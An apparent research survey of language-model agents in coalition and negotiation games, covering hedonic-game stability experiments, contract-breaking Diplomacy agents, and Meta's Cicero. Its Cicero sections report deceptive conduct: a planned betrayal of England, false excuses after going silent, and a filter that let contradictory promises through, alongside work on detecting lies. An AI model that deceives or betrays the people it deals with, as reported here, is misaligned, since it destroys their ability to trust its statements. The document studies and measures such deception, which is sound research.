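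In one task from the software-development test, the agent acting as chief technology officer received 25% of the reward for an estimated 5% to 12% of the work, while the programmer received the same share for 31% to 47%. The paper calls these rewards "human-assigned" in one passage, so they may not show how the agents would have divided the reward themselves.

### Running the standard games

*Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks* describes research on coalition formation by language models as "conspicuously absent", and its own experiments study preferences over groups, with no prize to divide. Several other experiments come close to the standard games but leave out an essential part. In *How Far Are We on the Decision-Making of LLMs?* (2024), models bid simultaneously for parts of a dollar and each gets what it asked for if the bids total no more than a dollar, so no model chooses a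 partner. In *MAgIC* (2023), airlines divide an airport's costs, but they need a unanimous vote, so no smaller coalition can win. Simulated party negotiations, as in *Digital Pantheon* (2026), include a choice of partners, but they also include policies and party loyalties, which make it hard to isolate bargaining power.

The game with votes of 3, 1 and 1 would be a good place to start, because it is small and Murnighan and Roth's experiment provides a human baseline. An experimenter could run language models with and without messages, and with and without a list of the winning coalitions. If the list raised the veto player's share, the models had probably failed to notice how much the other players needed the veto player. If messages lowered that share, as they did among people, the transcripts could show whether the two weaker players had agreed to hold out together or had only appealed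 to fairness.

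## Testing whether language models choose stable groups

In the games so far, players choose partners for the share of the prize they can get. In a hedonic game, each player ranks the groups it could belong to, with no prize to bargain over, and the outcome is a division of all the players into groups. The idea goes back to *Hedonic Coalitions* (Greenberg and Dreze, 1980), where players cared about both what they consumed and which group they were in. *Hedonic games* (Aziz and Savani, 2016) surveys the modern version, in which players care only about who is in their own group, not how everyone else is grouped.

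A grouping is Nash-stable if no player would rather join another group or be alone. It is individually stable if no player can make such a move without hurting someone in the group it joins. It is core-stable if no set of players would all be better off forming a new group together. Core stability applies the idea of the core to players' rankings of groups. *The Stability of Hedonic Coalition Structures* (Bogomolnaia and Jackson, 2002) is a standard reference for these concepts.

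Suppose Ann and Ben most want to be a pair and would rather be alone than in any group with Cy, while Cy wants as much company as possible. If Ann and Ben are together and Cy is alone, the grouping isn't Nash-stable, because Cy wants to join them. It is individually stable because Ann and Ben would object, and core-stable because they already have their favourite group.

Now suppose all three are musicians who like trios best, then playing alone, and duos least. If everyone is alone, nobody wants to join just one other player, so the grouping is Nash-stable. But it isn't core-stable, since all three would gain by forming a trio.

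Some games have no stable grouping of any of these kinds. In an example from Aziz and Savani, each of three players prefers being in a pair to being alone, and being alone to being in a group of three. Player 1 prefers 2 to 3 as a partner, 2 prefers 3 to 1, and 3 prefers 1 to 2. If 1 and 2 pair up, 2 would rather be with 3, who is alone and would agree. Then 3 would rather be with 1, and once they pair up, 1 would rather be with 2, which brings back the first pair.

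### Six agents and 200 questions

In *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks*, published in April 2026, Dongxin Guo, Jikun Wu and Siu-Ming Yiu tested whether language models settle into Nash-stable groups. They used two copies each of GPT-4, Claude-3 Opus and Llama-3-70B. Each agent $i$ has a score $c_{ij}$ between 0 and 1 for each skill $j$: mathematics, factual knowledge and logic. A group $S$ with $k$ members is worth

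$$v(S)=\frac13\sum_{j=1}^{3}\max_{i\in S}c_{ij}-0.15\,k^{1.3}.$$

A group's value $v(S)$ is the highest score among its members in each skill, averaged over the three skills, minus a coordination penalty that grows faster than the group's size. The $k$ members share this value equally, so each gets $v(S)/k$.

In each episode, the agents form groups to answer one question. They see the current groups and consider whether to stay or move, and one agent moves per round. The episode ends when nobody wants to move, or after 30 rounds. The researchers then ask each agent whether it would rather be in any other group or alone, repeating each question three times and taking the majority answer. They count the grouping as Nash-stable if no agent prefers an alternative. They run 400 episodes in each of six conditions, or 2,400 in total.

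The special prompt, called Coalition-of-Thought, instructs an agent to list the members' skills, look for gaps and overlaps, estimate how well each group would perform, consider the effort of coordinating and then state a preference.

| Condition | Groupings counted as stable | Consistency of preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Coalition-of-Thought | 73.2% | 0.86 |
| Majority vote over several chains of reasoning | 62.7% | 0.79 |
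| Ordinary step-by-step reasoning | 58.4% | 0.74 |
| Greedy matching | 52.1% | 0.71 |
| Standard prompt | 41.8% | 0.64 |
| Random groups | 28.3% | not reported |

Consistency is the probability that an agent gives the same preference when asked again. With the special prompt, the stability rate fell from 82.3% for four agents to 57.2% for ten.

Eslami (2026), in *Dynamic Coalition Formation and Communication Pricing in Skill-Based Agentic AI Systems*, treats the 2,400 episodes as a higher empirical standard than his own simulation, in which a program picks the agents. The 2,400-episode experiment uses real language models, but its payoffs have a serious problem.

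### Every agent is better off alone

The paper's worked example has three agents with different strengths. Agents 1 and 2 are worth 0.21 as a pair, or about 0.10 each, and all three together get 0.02 each. Guo, Wu and Yiu use these numbers to show that larger groups can be worse, but they don't give the payoffs for being alone, which are 0.31, 0.30 and 0.34. The other two pairs get 0.12 per member. Every agent therefore gets more alone than in any group, so the only Nash-stable grouping has everyone alone.

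The agents in the actual experiment have higher scores, but they still do better alone. Each gets between 0.51 and 0.57 alone, while the best pair, the first GPT-4 agent and the second Claude-3 agent, gives each member 0.19. Even a question that needs only one skill can't make a partner worthwhile. With these costs, a pair with perfect scores gives each member only 0.315, while the weakest agent working alone on its weakest skill gets 0.40.

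The appendix tests other coordination costs, but even with no such cost, the first GPT-4 agent and its best partner would each get less together than alone. The agents have such similar skills that this partner raises the average score only from 0.72 to 0.75, and the two have to share that score.

Yet with the special prompt, the agents formed an average of 2.8 groups per episode, averaging 2.1 members each. If every agent had ended up alone in 73.2% of episodes, the average would have been at least 4.7 groups. An average of 2.8 means that every agent ended up alone in at most 36% of episodes, so at least half of the groupings counted as stable were not stable under the paper's payoffs.

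The baseline results support the same conclusion. There are 203 ways to divide six agents into groups and only one is Nash-stable, so random groupings should almost never pass, but 28.3% did. Greedy matching supposedly puts each agent in the group with the highest payoff per member. A program that followed this rule would put every agent in a group of its own and score 100%, but the reported score is 52.1%.

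One of the paper's examples of success shows what probably went wrong. An agent working alone joins two others because its mathematics complements their factual knowledge, and the groups soon stop changing. But by the formula, joining lowers the agent's payoff from 0.57 to 0.04. The printed prompt gives agents the skill scores but asks them to estimate performance and coordination costs themselves, so they may not have known how large those costs were.

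The agents' preferences may still have been sensible for answering questions, since groups formed with the special prompt averaged 0.81 on accuracy, compared with 0.72 for the standard prompt. If so, the stability analysis used different payoffs from the ones the agents were pursuing. The special prompt made agents much less likely to ask for a different group, but the results don't show that it helped them find groups they had no reason to leave.

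There is also some doubt about which tests produced these figures. Guo's doctoral thesis, *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), reports the same 73.2%, 58.4% and 41.8%, but for games with 4, 8 and 16 agents, not six.

### Consistent preferences or correct ones

Guo, Wu and Yiu argue that stability depends mainly on whether agents' preferences are consistent, not on whether they are correct. An agent can settle in an inferior group if it always prefers that group. It can't settle if it keeps changing its mind, and in one episode with the standard prompt, an agent repeatedly joined and left the same group. Consistency plausibly helps, but it is not always enough, since the three players in Aziz and Savani's example have perfectly consistent preferences and never settle.

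The theoretical argument is a lower bound on the probability of a stable grouping. The researchers count about 15 decisions, of which five are close calls. Agents are consistent 86% of the time on the close calls and 98% on the other ten. The bound multiplies these probabilities together, then multiplies by the chance that consistent agents reach a stable grouping, which the researchers put at 0.90:

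$$0.86^5\times0.98^{10}\times0.90\approx0.35.$$

This multiplication assumes that the decisions are independent, which the researchers acknowledge is a simplification. Two copies of one model may well give inconsistent answers on the same comparisons. If the five close decisions are independent, all five are consistent 47% of the time. Without that assumption, the figure could be anywhere from 30% to 86%.

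The 0.90 is also an estimate from the experiment itself. The theory guarantees only 0.38, which would lower the bound to about 14%. Even the 0.38 requires any two different payoffs for an agent to be at least 0.08 apart, but the first GPT-4 agent's payoffs from pairing with the other GPT-4 agent and with the first Claude-3 agent differ by only 0.003. It is therefore not very informative that the observed 73.2% lies above the bound.

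Over the five conditions with recorded preferences, consistency predicts the stability rate almost perfectly (R² = 0.99). But consistency is also almost perfectly correlated (above 0.99) with correctness, measured by how well the preferences match the payoffs, so we can't tell from five data points which of them matters for stability.

Varying the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, allows a better comparison. Agents with the special prompt at temperature 0.7 were as consistent as agents with the standard prompt at temperature 0 (both 0.64), and their correctness was similar (0.61 and 0.58). Yet 54.3% of groupings counted as stable with the special prompt, compared with 41.8% with the standard one. Something else about the special prompt must matter, and it may simply make agents more inclined to say they will stay.

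### Three things called stability

Researchers can call a group stable because its members state no preference for moving, because they don't leave when they could, or because the group survives many rounds of play. A group can meet one of these criteria and fail another. A model may state no preference for moving and then leave after a bad result, and a group may last only because its members have no alternative.

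Guo, Wu and Yiu measured agents' stated preferences. Their program moved agents between groups, but each move reflected only a stated preference, based on a description of the group rather than experience of working in it. Each episode concerned a single question, so the experiment can't show whether groups would last.

An agent may say it wants to move to another group even when it would gain nothing by moving. *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (2026) compares people and language models in a game where the numbers chosen by a group's members have to add up to a target. People changed their numbers less as they approached the target, and 19% of those in large groups kept the same number for an entire game, while language models kept switching. An experimenter could check for this habit by offering agents a move to a group identical to their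 own.

Research on matching uses a stricter test. A matching is stable if it has no blocking pairs, which are pairs of agents who would both rather be with each other than with their assigned partners. *Matching Markets Meet LLMs* (2025) also measures the percentage of agents who belong to at least one blocking pair. Because the preferences are known, researchers can check stability without asking the model. In *Reasoning with Preference Constraints* (2025), even reasoning models had difficulty producing stable matchings of students to places.

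*From Preference to Reciprocity* (2026) applies the test to preferences that a language model generated, in a simulated marriage market with 50 men and 50 women. The Gale–Shapley algorithm, in which one side proposes and the other holds on to its best offer so far, left no blocking pairs, as theory guarantees. A language model given all the rankings and asked to write out a matching left 9.40 on average. When simulated individuals made their own proposals, the best method left an average of 16.28. That is under 1% of the 2,450 man–woman pairs who were not matched to each other, so counting blocking pairs describes the result more fairly than calling it stable or unstable.

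### Choosing partners and leaving them

Other experiments let language models choose partners, but few let those partners refuse or leave. Wang, Chiu and colleagues (2026), in *Not Birds of a Feather*, had Claude Haiku 4.5 choose one of six partners for a task. It was told that the candidates had equal abilities and differed only in personality. In 150 trials, the choosing agent had no assigned personality and picked the conscientious candidate 68.7% of the time, the open one 22.0% and the neurotic one 9.3%. It never picked the extraverted, agreeable or balanced candidates. In another 225 trials, agents with an assigned personality chose partners like themselves less often than chance.

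The instructions gave the model little information besides personality, which probably exaggerated personality's effect. The model's choice also depended on the task, with the open candidate chosen for every creative task and the conscientious one for 96.7% of the planning tasks. If agents could regroup between tasks, a group that suited everyone during a creative task might break up when planning began.

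Hedonic games may also be the wrong model for some of these choices, because they assume that an agent cares only about who is in its own group. In *Emergence of Preferential Attachment and Glass-Ceiling Effects in Autonomous Networks of LLMs* (2026), agents preferred to connect with others who already had many connections, which can shut out capable agents. An agent with that preference also cares about what happens outside its group.

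*Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (2025) comes closer to measuring departures, because it tracks how the links between agents change. Agents with a reputation system formed dense clusters of cooperators and isolated the defectors. In one scenario, agents without a reputation system had only sparse, loose links. In *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents* (2025), players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma could leave a match for a new opponent, but the researchers did not examine partner choice in depth.

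Group survival is easiest to study in systems that reorganize themselves over a long project. The research agents in *AutoScientists* (2026) discuss possible directions and write their own list of teams, which they can later merge, split or retire. It would be simple to record how long each team lasts, but the record should also include why it ended, because a team may end when its research direction stops producing improvements, even if no member wanted to leave.

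| Measurement | What it captures |
|---|---|
| Guo, Wu and Yiu's questions about other groups | Stated wishes to move |
| Blocking pairs in the simulated marriage market | Pairs who would both prefer to switch, according to a model's scores |
| Wang and colleagues' choice of one partner | Initial preference only |
| Changing links under a reputation system | Actual departures, along with new connections |
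| Team lists in *AutoScientists* | Survival, if researchers also record why teams end |

A better experiment would start with payoffs that make groups worth forming and that the agents know. Aziz and Savani's three-player example would make a useful control. No grouping in it is stable, so if agents who know their rankings still say they are content, their answers are not a reliable measure of stability. The three-musician game would test whether agents who are each right to stay alone can agree to move together. After that, the experimenter could let the agents play for several rounds, collect their payoffs and leave their groups whenever they like.

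## Measuring kept and broken agreements with agents trained for Diplomacy

In the board game Diplomacy, players make promises, and researchers can compare these with the orders the players then submit. This isn't possible in a hedonic game, where a player never promises to stay in its group and so can leave without breaking its word.

### Why powers need allies

In Diplomacy, seven powers compete on a map of Europe with 75 regions, 34 of which are supply centers. A power that controls 18 centers wins outright, and the number it controls also limits how many armies and fleets it can keep. In each spring and fall turn, players first talk in private pairs and then submit all their orders at the same time. A unit can hold its position, move to an adjacent region or support another unit, including another power's. Fleets can also carry armies across water. If two units contest a region, the one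 with more support usually prevails; with equal support, usually neither moves. *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Brown, Dinan and colleagues, 2022) explains that the support rule makes it hard to advance alone, and that no agreement between players is binding.

Suppose Blue has one army in each of two centers, North and South. Red and Green each have one army that can reach North and one that can reach South. Neither can take a center alone, since it would have one army against one. They agree that Red will attack North with Green's support, while Green attacks South with Red's support. If both keep their word and Blue's armies hold, both attacks succeed by two to one.

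But Red and Green have each left a home center empty, within reach of the other's supporting army. Green could send that army into Red's home center instead of supporting Red. Red's attack would fail, and Green would gain two centers, one of them with Red's help. The table shows each power's change in centers, with Red's first. It assumes that the turn is in fall, when centers change hands, and that Blue's defeated armies disband.

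| | Green keeps its promise | Green breaks its promise |
|---|---|---|
| Red keeps its promise | +1, +1 | −1, +2 |
| Red breaks its promise | +2, −1 | 0, 0 |

This is a strict alliance dilemma in Hughes and colleagues' sense, since each power gains by breaking its promise but both do better if both keep theirs. We would expect both to break their promises if this were the last turn, but in a longer game Red can retaliate.

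### Agents that learned without talking

Programs first learned Diplomacy in its no-press form, where players submit orders but can't send messages. In 2019, Paquette and colleagues trained a neural network called DipNet to imitate the moves in about 150,000 human games, and it easily beat the earlier hand-written programs. Researchers then improved on imitation with reinforcement learning and regret matching, which searches for an equilibrium by repeatedly shifting towards moves that would have done better.

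Some agents learned by self-play without any human games. In a balanced two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, enough self-play can produce a strategy that no opponent can beat on average. That guarantee doesn't hold when players need allies. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, report that a self-play method was superhuman in two-player versions of Diplomacy but did poorly in games with several people, where its moves didn't fit what potential allies expected. Self-play can settle on any convention that the agent's copies share, just as self-taught drivers could settle on the left side of the road in a country that drives on the right.

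The remedy was to penalize an agent for straying too far from human play. If $\tau(a)$ is the probability that a person would choose move $a$, and $Q(a)$ is the move's estimated value, the agent chooses it with a probability proportional to

$$\tau(a)\,e^{Q(a)/\lambda}.$$

A large λ keeps the agent close to human habits, while a small one lets it favor actions with higher value. Suppose people attack 10% of the time and otherwise hold their position, but attacking is worth 0.1 more than holding. The agent attacks 23% of the time with λ at 0.1 and 94% of the time with λ at 0.02.

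Meta's no-press agent Diplodocus, introduced in 2022, used this approach and reached expert level. It could also win people's trust without words. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, include an account by Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who helped develop Meta's later agent Cicero. Zijlstra was playing Austria when Diplodocus, playing Italy, entered one of his home centers, which looked like an act of war. It then repeatedly supported his units when they didn't need it. He took this as an offer of friendship and left himself a little open, and Diplodocus immediately launched a crippling attack.

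Zijlstra had good reason to feel betrayed, but Diplodocus had made no promise that could be compared with its orders. In no-press games, researchers can count how often one power supports or attacks another, but they have to infer what either side agreed to.

### Contracts that agents can break

Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022), in *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods for the board game of Diplomacy*, made promises explicit by adding contracts to no-press agents. The agents had learned from human games and then through reinforcement learning, but they did not learn further during the main experiments. They followed a programmed negotiation procedure, unlike the agents in Gifting, which learned to use contracts.

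The first of two protocols, Mutual Proposal, allows only one kind of contract, peace for the coming turn. Neither side may move against the other's units, enter or hold its supply centers, or help anyone else do so. An agent simulates the turn with and without peace, and proposes peace if it improves the agent's estimated chance of winning. The contract takes effect if both sides propose it.

Under Propose-Choose, each agent offers every other agent one contract that specifies all the orders both sides will give next turn. Each agent then selects one contract from those it has sent or received, and two agents have a deal only if they select the same one. An agent that asks for too much is therefore likely to lose its partner to another agent.

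The agents look for contracts that maximize the Nash product,

$$(d_1-d_1^0)(d_2-d_2^0),$$

where $d_1$ and $d_2$ are the two sides' estimated chances of winning under the contract, and $d_1^0$ and $d_2^0$ are their chances without it. Suppose one contract would add 6 percentage points for the first agent and 1 for the second, while another would add 3 for each. The products are 6 and 9, so the agents prefer the equal gains, although the first contract has the larger total. They also estimate what each side could get by dealing with someone else, which raises the value of having no deal with this partner.

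When contracts were binding, agents that could negotiate won up to 2.49 times as often as those that couldn't under Propose-Choose, and up to 1.56 times as often under Mutual Proposal. Their advantage grew with the number of negotiators in the game. Kramár and colleagues then let agents break contracts and compared several types of agent.

| Agent | Behaviour after signing a contract |
|---|---|
| Baseline Negotiator | Keeps it |
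| Simple Deviator | Chooses orders as if it had signed nothing |
| Conditional Deviator | Assumes its partner will comply and breaks the contract if that looks profitable |
| Binary Negotiator | Keeps it, but makes no further deals with an agent that breaks one with it |
| Sanctioning Agent | Keeps it, but tries to reduce the winning chances of an agent that breaks one with it |
| Learned Deviator | Keeps it until a breach looks profitable enough and retaliation weak enough |

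Conditional Deviators won two to three times as often as Baseline Negotiators, who kept trusting them no matter how often the deviators broke agreements. This advantage shrank or disappeared against Binary Negotiators. Sanctioning Agents did better against the deviators than Binary Negotiators did, and won much more often than the deviators when they outnumbered them.

When another player breaks an agreement with a Sanctioning Agent, the agent starts to maximize its own chance of winning minus the deviator's. It would accept a drop of 2 percentage points in its own chance to lower the deviator's by 3. Only the cheated agent responds this way, so the deterrent doesn't depend on the deviator's reputation spreading to other players.

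The Learned Deviator was a harder test, because Kramár and colleagues tuned it against six Sanctioning Agents. They tried different thresholds for the gain it required before breaking an agreement and for how strong its opponents could still be. At the best settings, it won only 1.7% more often than a Sanctioning Agent under Mutual Proposal and 1.0% more often under Propose-Choose. They ran a little over 40,000 games per setting, which by a rough calculation gives a margin of error of nearly 3%, so the true advantage may be zero.

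The Learned Deviator kept 99.8% of its contracts under Mutual Proposal and 99.7% under Propose-Choose. These rates make it seem more trustworthy than it was, because a game contains many contracts and one well-timed breach can decide the outcome. In the Mutual Proposal games where it broke a contract, it waited until turn 82 on average. Those games averaged 101 turns, and it won 53.1% of them. But the agent was probably already in a strong position when it chose to break its word, so its 1.7% advantage over all games is a better measure of what betrayal gained.

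Punishment therefore works well in these experiments, but the designers built it into the agents. Punishing a deviator hurts the punisher too, and Kramár and colleagues found that a population of Sanctioning Agents was only close to an equilibrium. Agents that continued to learn might stop punishing or start to break contracts. The contracts also cover only two players and one turn, whereas a human alliance may rest on a vague understanding that lasts for years.

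### How Cicero chose its words

Cicero, which Meta introduced in 2022, played full-press Diplomacy in ordinary English. Bakhtin and colleagues combined a language model with a planning program, which worked as follows:

1. The planner predicts every player's orders from the board and the conversations.
2. It chooses Cicero's own orders. For the player Cicero is addressing, it selects orders that the player is likely to accept and that would help Cicero.
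3. The language model writes a message that fits both sets of orders, which the developers call intents.
4. Filters reject messages that make no sense, contradict the intents or would reduce Cicero's expected score.
5. The planner recalculates whenever Cicero sends or receives a message. At the end of the turn, Cicero plays its latest plan.

Cicero's language model learned from 12.9 million messages in human games. To teach it how messages relate to orders, the developers labelled each message with the orders it implied, using another model trained on situations where players appeared to be truthful. In an expert review of 126 situations, 93% of Cicero's messages matched its plan before filtering, compared with 83% for a version that was given the board but not the intended orders.

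Cicero played 40 games in an online league between August and October 2022. Its average score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its 82 human opponents, and it ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game. Players had only five minutes to negotiate each turn, which may have helped conceal Cicero's mistakes.

The opponents weren't told that they were facing a program. Brown and colleagues explain that in earlier no-press experiments, some people had tried to identify the agent so they could attack it. Each game ended after the year 1908, so nobody could retaliate for a betrayal on the last turn.

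### The dispute over Cicero's honesty

Bakhtin and colleagues describe Cicero as "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". One of them, Mike Lewis, went further and wrote that Cicero would "never intentionally backstab". In *AI Deception* (2023), Park, Goldstein and colleagues quote that remark and argue that the game transcripts contradict it.

In the strongest case that Park and colleagues describe, Cicero played France and agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then promised to defend England there. Once England believed this, Cicero told Germany that the two of them were ready to attack. Park and colleagues call this premeditated because Cicero had made the plan with Germany before promising to defend England. In another game, Cicero played Austria and attacked Russia despite a non-aggression agreement. When the human player asked why, Cicero replied that it had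 expected Russia to attack first.

The developers defend Cicero by saying that it sometimes changes its mind. A forum essay, *We need to talk about Cicero*, concedes that this is technically possible even in the North Sea case, because the planner could have changed Cicero's intents between messages. But it argues that a player who revises its plans this conveniently is deceptive in any sense that matters to the victim.

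Zijlstra's account in *AI Finds A Way* partly supports the developers. He recalls that when Cicero planned to betray a player, it usually stopped writing to them, because the filters rejected every honest message as harmful to its prospects. But in the next turn it would often apologize and claim that it hadn't seen the player's message in time. Park and colleagues report that after a ten-minute technical failure, Cicero made a similar excuse, saying it had been on the phone with its girlfriend. The intents covered only planned orders, so they didn't prevent false statements about the past or about Cicero itself.

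The design also tied Cicero's messages to its current plan much more strongly than it tied the plan to earlier messages. When Cicero chose its own orders, it maximized their estimated value plus 0.003 times the logarithm of their probability, given the conversation. Even if the conversation made keeping a promise 99 times as likely as breaking it, Cicero would break it for a gain of more than about 0.014 in estimated value, or 1.4 percentage points of the final score if values are on that scale. Cicero could therefore make a sincere promise and abandon it minutes later for a small gain.

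"Largely honest" fairly describes how Cicero composed messages about its next move, but not how reliable it was as an ally. Lewis's stronger claim is hard to defend without Cicero's recorded intents for the disputed games. In a test, Cicero's filter caught only 65% of the messages that contradicted its intents, so some false promises probably got through. Park and colleagues picked out striking cases, which can't show how often Cicero broke its word or whether human players did so more often.

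### Comparing Cicero with people

Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, ran 24 games, each with two to four people and Cicero in the remaining seats. They told the participants that some players were programs. Before each negotiation, people entered the orders they planned to give, and the researchers logged Cicero's intents. People also marked their own lies and the messages they suspected were lies.

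A program extracted promised and suggested moves from the messages. It counted a commitment as broken if the sender's final orders didn't include the promised move. It counted persuasion as successful if the recipient made a suggested move that wasn't in their original plan.

| Sender and recipient | Broken commitments, as a share of messages | Success rate of persuasion attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Human to human | 1.5% | 21.1% |
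| Human to Cicero | 1.2% | 8.6% |
| Cicero to human | 0.76% | 10.9% |
| Cicero to Cicero | 0.57% | 7.0% |

Wongkamjan and colleagues conclude that people are more deceptive and more persuasive than Cicero. The evidence on deception is weaker than it looks, because Cicero sent about twice as many messages per game, which lowers its rate of broken commitments per message. Their counts per game are almost the same, at 1.3 broken commitments for each Cicero player and 1.4 for each human. Ideally, the counts would be divided by the number of promises, since a talkative player may make fewer promises per message. In an accuracy check, only 51% of the broken commitments that the detection program flagged were real.

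People suspected 14.4% of Cicero's messages of being lies, compared with 7.1% of those from other people. They also admitted to lying more often to Cicero than to each other. The researchers report rates of 3.7% for lies to Cicero and 0.6% for lies to people, but they divide both counts by all the messages people sent. Dividing by the messages sent to each kind of player gives 5.3% and 2.0%, a smaller but still substantial difference. Participants became good at identifying Cicero, so distrust of programs may partly explain why it persuaded fewer people.

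Cicero won 20 of the 24 games. It held 99 of the 168 seats, so it would have won about 14 if all players had been equally skilled. Its messages may have contributed little to this success. In 180 games among seven copies of Cicero, three of which could communicate, messages about game actions were worth only 0.2 centers more than random messages (95% interval −0.5 to 0.9). Playing France instead of Russia was worth 2.8 centers. Kramár and colleagues' agents gained far more from negotiation, perhaps because their contracts bound both sides to exact orders.

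### Coding a betrayal

Researchers can show that a player broke a promise by comparing the promise with the player's orders. To show that the player planned to break it, they also need to know what the player intended when it made the promise and what it learned afterwards.

| Code | Plan at the time of the promise | Before the final orders | Final order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept promise | Matches the promise | Anything | As promised |
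| Planned betrayal | Contradicts the promise | Anything | Breaks the promise |
| Response to new information | Matches the promise | A relevant message or event | Breaks the promise |
| Unexplained change | Matches the promise | Nothing relevant | Breaks the promise |
| Mistake | Matches the promise | The player enters the wrong order | Breaks the promise |

Suppose Green promises to support Red's attack on North. If Green's recorded plan already sends the army it promised into Red's home center, Green has planned a betrayal. If Green intended to help until Blue revealed that Red was about to attack Green, it broke the promise in response to new information. The board doesn't change during a negotiation, so new information that affects a promise about the current turn usually has to come from a message. For a promise about later turns, researchers should also check what has happened on the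 board.

An agent that constantly recalculates can exploit this scheme, since its plan may match each promise at the moment it speaks. Researchers could test for this by restarting the planner many times from the moment of the promise, with no further messages. If the agent usually breaks the promise anyway, the betrayal was predictable, and saying that it changed its mind is a poor excuse. Kramár and colleagues' Conditional Deviators would fail this test. They choose their orders only after signing a contract, so they have no plan to cheat when they sign, but they need no new information to break the contract.

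It also helps to record whether the player warned its partner, and how much each gained or lost. A player that changes plans and says so at once gives its partner a chance to adjust. Cicero's silences would count as failures to warn if it had made an earlier promise. Its excuses belong in a separate category for false statements, because they weren't promises.

Vague promises are harder to code as kept or broken. In one of Wongkamjan and colleagues' games, a human playing Italy deceived Cicero by agreeing to an alliance, but the program couldn't detect this because Italy hadn't promised a specific move. Human coders would have to decide which later orders are inconsistent with the alliance. They should set these rules before they see who won, and could then apply them to general language models that play without special training.

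### Spotting a deceptive offer

*Should I Trust You?* (Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses Cicero's estimates of how good a position is to calculate three warning signs of a false promise before a player relies on it. Bait is what the recipient would gain by accepting an offer if the proposer kept its word. Switch is what the recipient would lose if it accepted and the proposer then betrayed it. Edge is what a proposer planning betrayal would gain from the recipient's acceptance.

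In the example with Red and Green, suppose Red planned to move its northern army home before Green proposed the joint attack. The bait is 1 center, because Red would gain North instead of nothing. The switch is 2 centers, the difference between gaining a center and losing one. The edge is also 2 centers, because Red's acceptance lets Green take South and an empty home center, while Red's original plan would have blocked both moves.

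These numbers would be the same if Green were sincere, so they measure the temptation to betray, not the intention. The researchers therefore trained a classifier that combined them with the wording of the message. They tested it on 1,000 messages from human games, 80 of which were lies. It flagged 20 messages as lies and was right about 19. It missed 61 lies, 41 of which contained no proposal that the system could extract. Its one false alarm was a German offer to Russia that Germany kept, although it could have profited from breaking it.

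In a larger collection of games that included Cicero, human reviewers confirmed 72.7% of the messages the classifier flagged. The reviewers compared promises with final orders, so this test measured broken commitments but couldn't establish whether the sender had planned to break them. It also didn't measure how many lies the classifier missed.

The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 did much worse when the researchers prompted it to judge the messages directly. In the first test, it flagged 45.5% of them, and only 9.5% of its flags were correct, barely better than the 8% expected from flagging at random. It tended to treat any difference between a proposal and the orders Cicero predicted as a sign of deception, although a player often has several reasonable moves. This is a small model, so the result is weak evidence of how well the best current models would do.

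## Measuring alliances when general language models play Diplomacy

Cicero learned to negotiate from millions of messages in human games of Diplomacy. A general language model hasn't had that training, so it needs a harness, a program that describes the game to the model, delivers its messages and submits its orders. In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025) built a harness that works with ordinary models, including some small enough to run on a home computer.

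### What the harness supplies

Each turn works as follows:

1. The harness describes the board in text. For each of the model's units, it lists the neighbouring regions, the nearest enemy units and the nearest supply centers that the model doesn't control.
2. The models negotiate. In each round they all write at the same time, either privately or to everyone.
3. Each model summarizes the talks, updates its goals and labels every other power as an enemy, unfriendly, neutral, friendly or an ally. It also keeps a private diary that it can read in later turns.
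4. The harness lists legal orders and the model chooses its own. If a reply is invalid or takes more than 30 seconds, the harness asks again. If that fails too, the unit holds its position.

Some of these details could make a model look like a worse ally than it is. According to its instructions, the list of legal orders leaves out support for other powers' units, so the model has to work out for itself how to help an ally. It also won't see the full negotiation log when it chooses its orders, so it may accidentally break a promise that its summary left out.

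The model is also asked to say in the summary which of the agreed moves it intends to make. Researchers could use the answers to separate planned betrayals from changes of mind, although Duffy and colleagues don't report doing so.

The wording of the instructions strongly affects how models play. Mistral-Small held its position in 58.9% of its orders with the original wording, but in only 24.1% after Duffy and colleagues rewrote the instructions three times to encourage attacks. Devstral-Small, another small model, won 9 of 10 games as France with the most aggressive wording, compared with 3 of 10 before. One of the rewrites told models to support their own attacks first and their allies' second. Under that instruction, a low rate of support for allies would be weak evidence of a model's own inclinations.

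### Twenty games as France

For the main benchmark, Duffy and colleagues used simpler instructions that still told models to expand aggressively. Each tested model played France in 20 games against six copies of Devstral-Small. Each turn had three rounds of negotiation, and the games ended in 1925 at the latest.

A model's score is the number of years it survives plus its final number of supply centers, and a winner gets an extra point for each year left before 1925. The published scores imply that years count from 1900. A model that plays France and holds only its three original centers until 1925 would therefore score 28.

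| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| o3 | 41.2 ± 3.1 |
| Kimi-K2 | 40.6 ± 3.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 39.5 ± 2.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 38.1 ± 2.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 35.4 ± 2.1 |
| Mistral-Small 3.2 | 31.1 ± 1.1 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 29.4 ± 1.0 |

The margins appear to be 95% intervals. They overlap for the first four models in the table, so 20 games are too few to rank the best models but enough to separate strong models from weak ones. The game engine rejected between 6% and 14% of the models' orders, which is a lot in a game where one failed support can ruin a joint attack.

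The score measures conquest, and a model could earn a high score without any allies. The benchmark also tests each model in only one seat and against one kind of opponent, so its diplomatic results measure only how well each model manages relations with Devstral-Small.

### Adjusting ratings for military size

To measure relationships, Duffy and colleagues converted the five labels to numbers, from −2 for an enemy to 2 for an ally. Each model chooses its own labels, as they clarify in the version published at the AAAI conference in 2026.

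Players usually become less popular as they grow, so a simple average of ratings would make a losing model look like a good diplomat. The researchers instead compared each model's ratings with the average for all models with the same size military, and averaged the differences across sizes. Suppose models receive −0.2 on average when they have five units and −0.8 when they have ten. A model that receives 0 and −0.4 at those sizes is ahead by 0.2 and 0.4, so its adjusted rating is 0.3.

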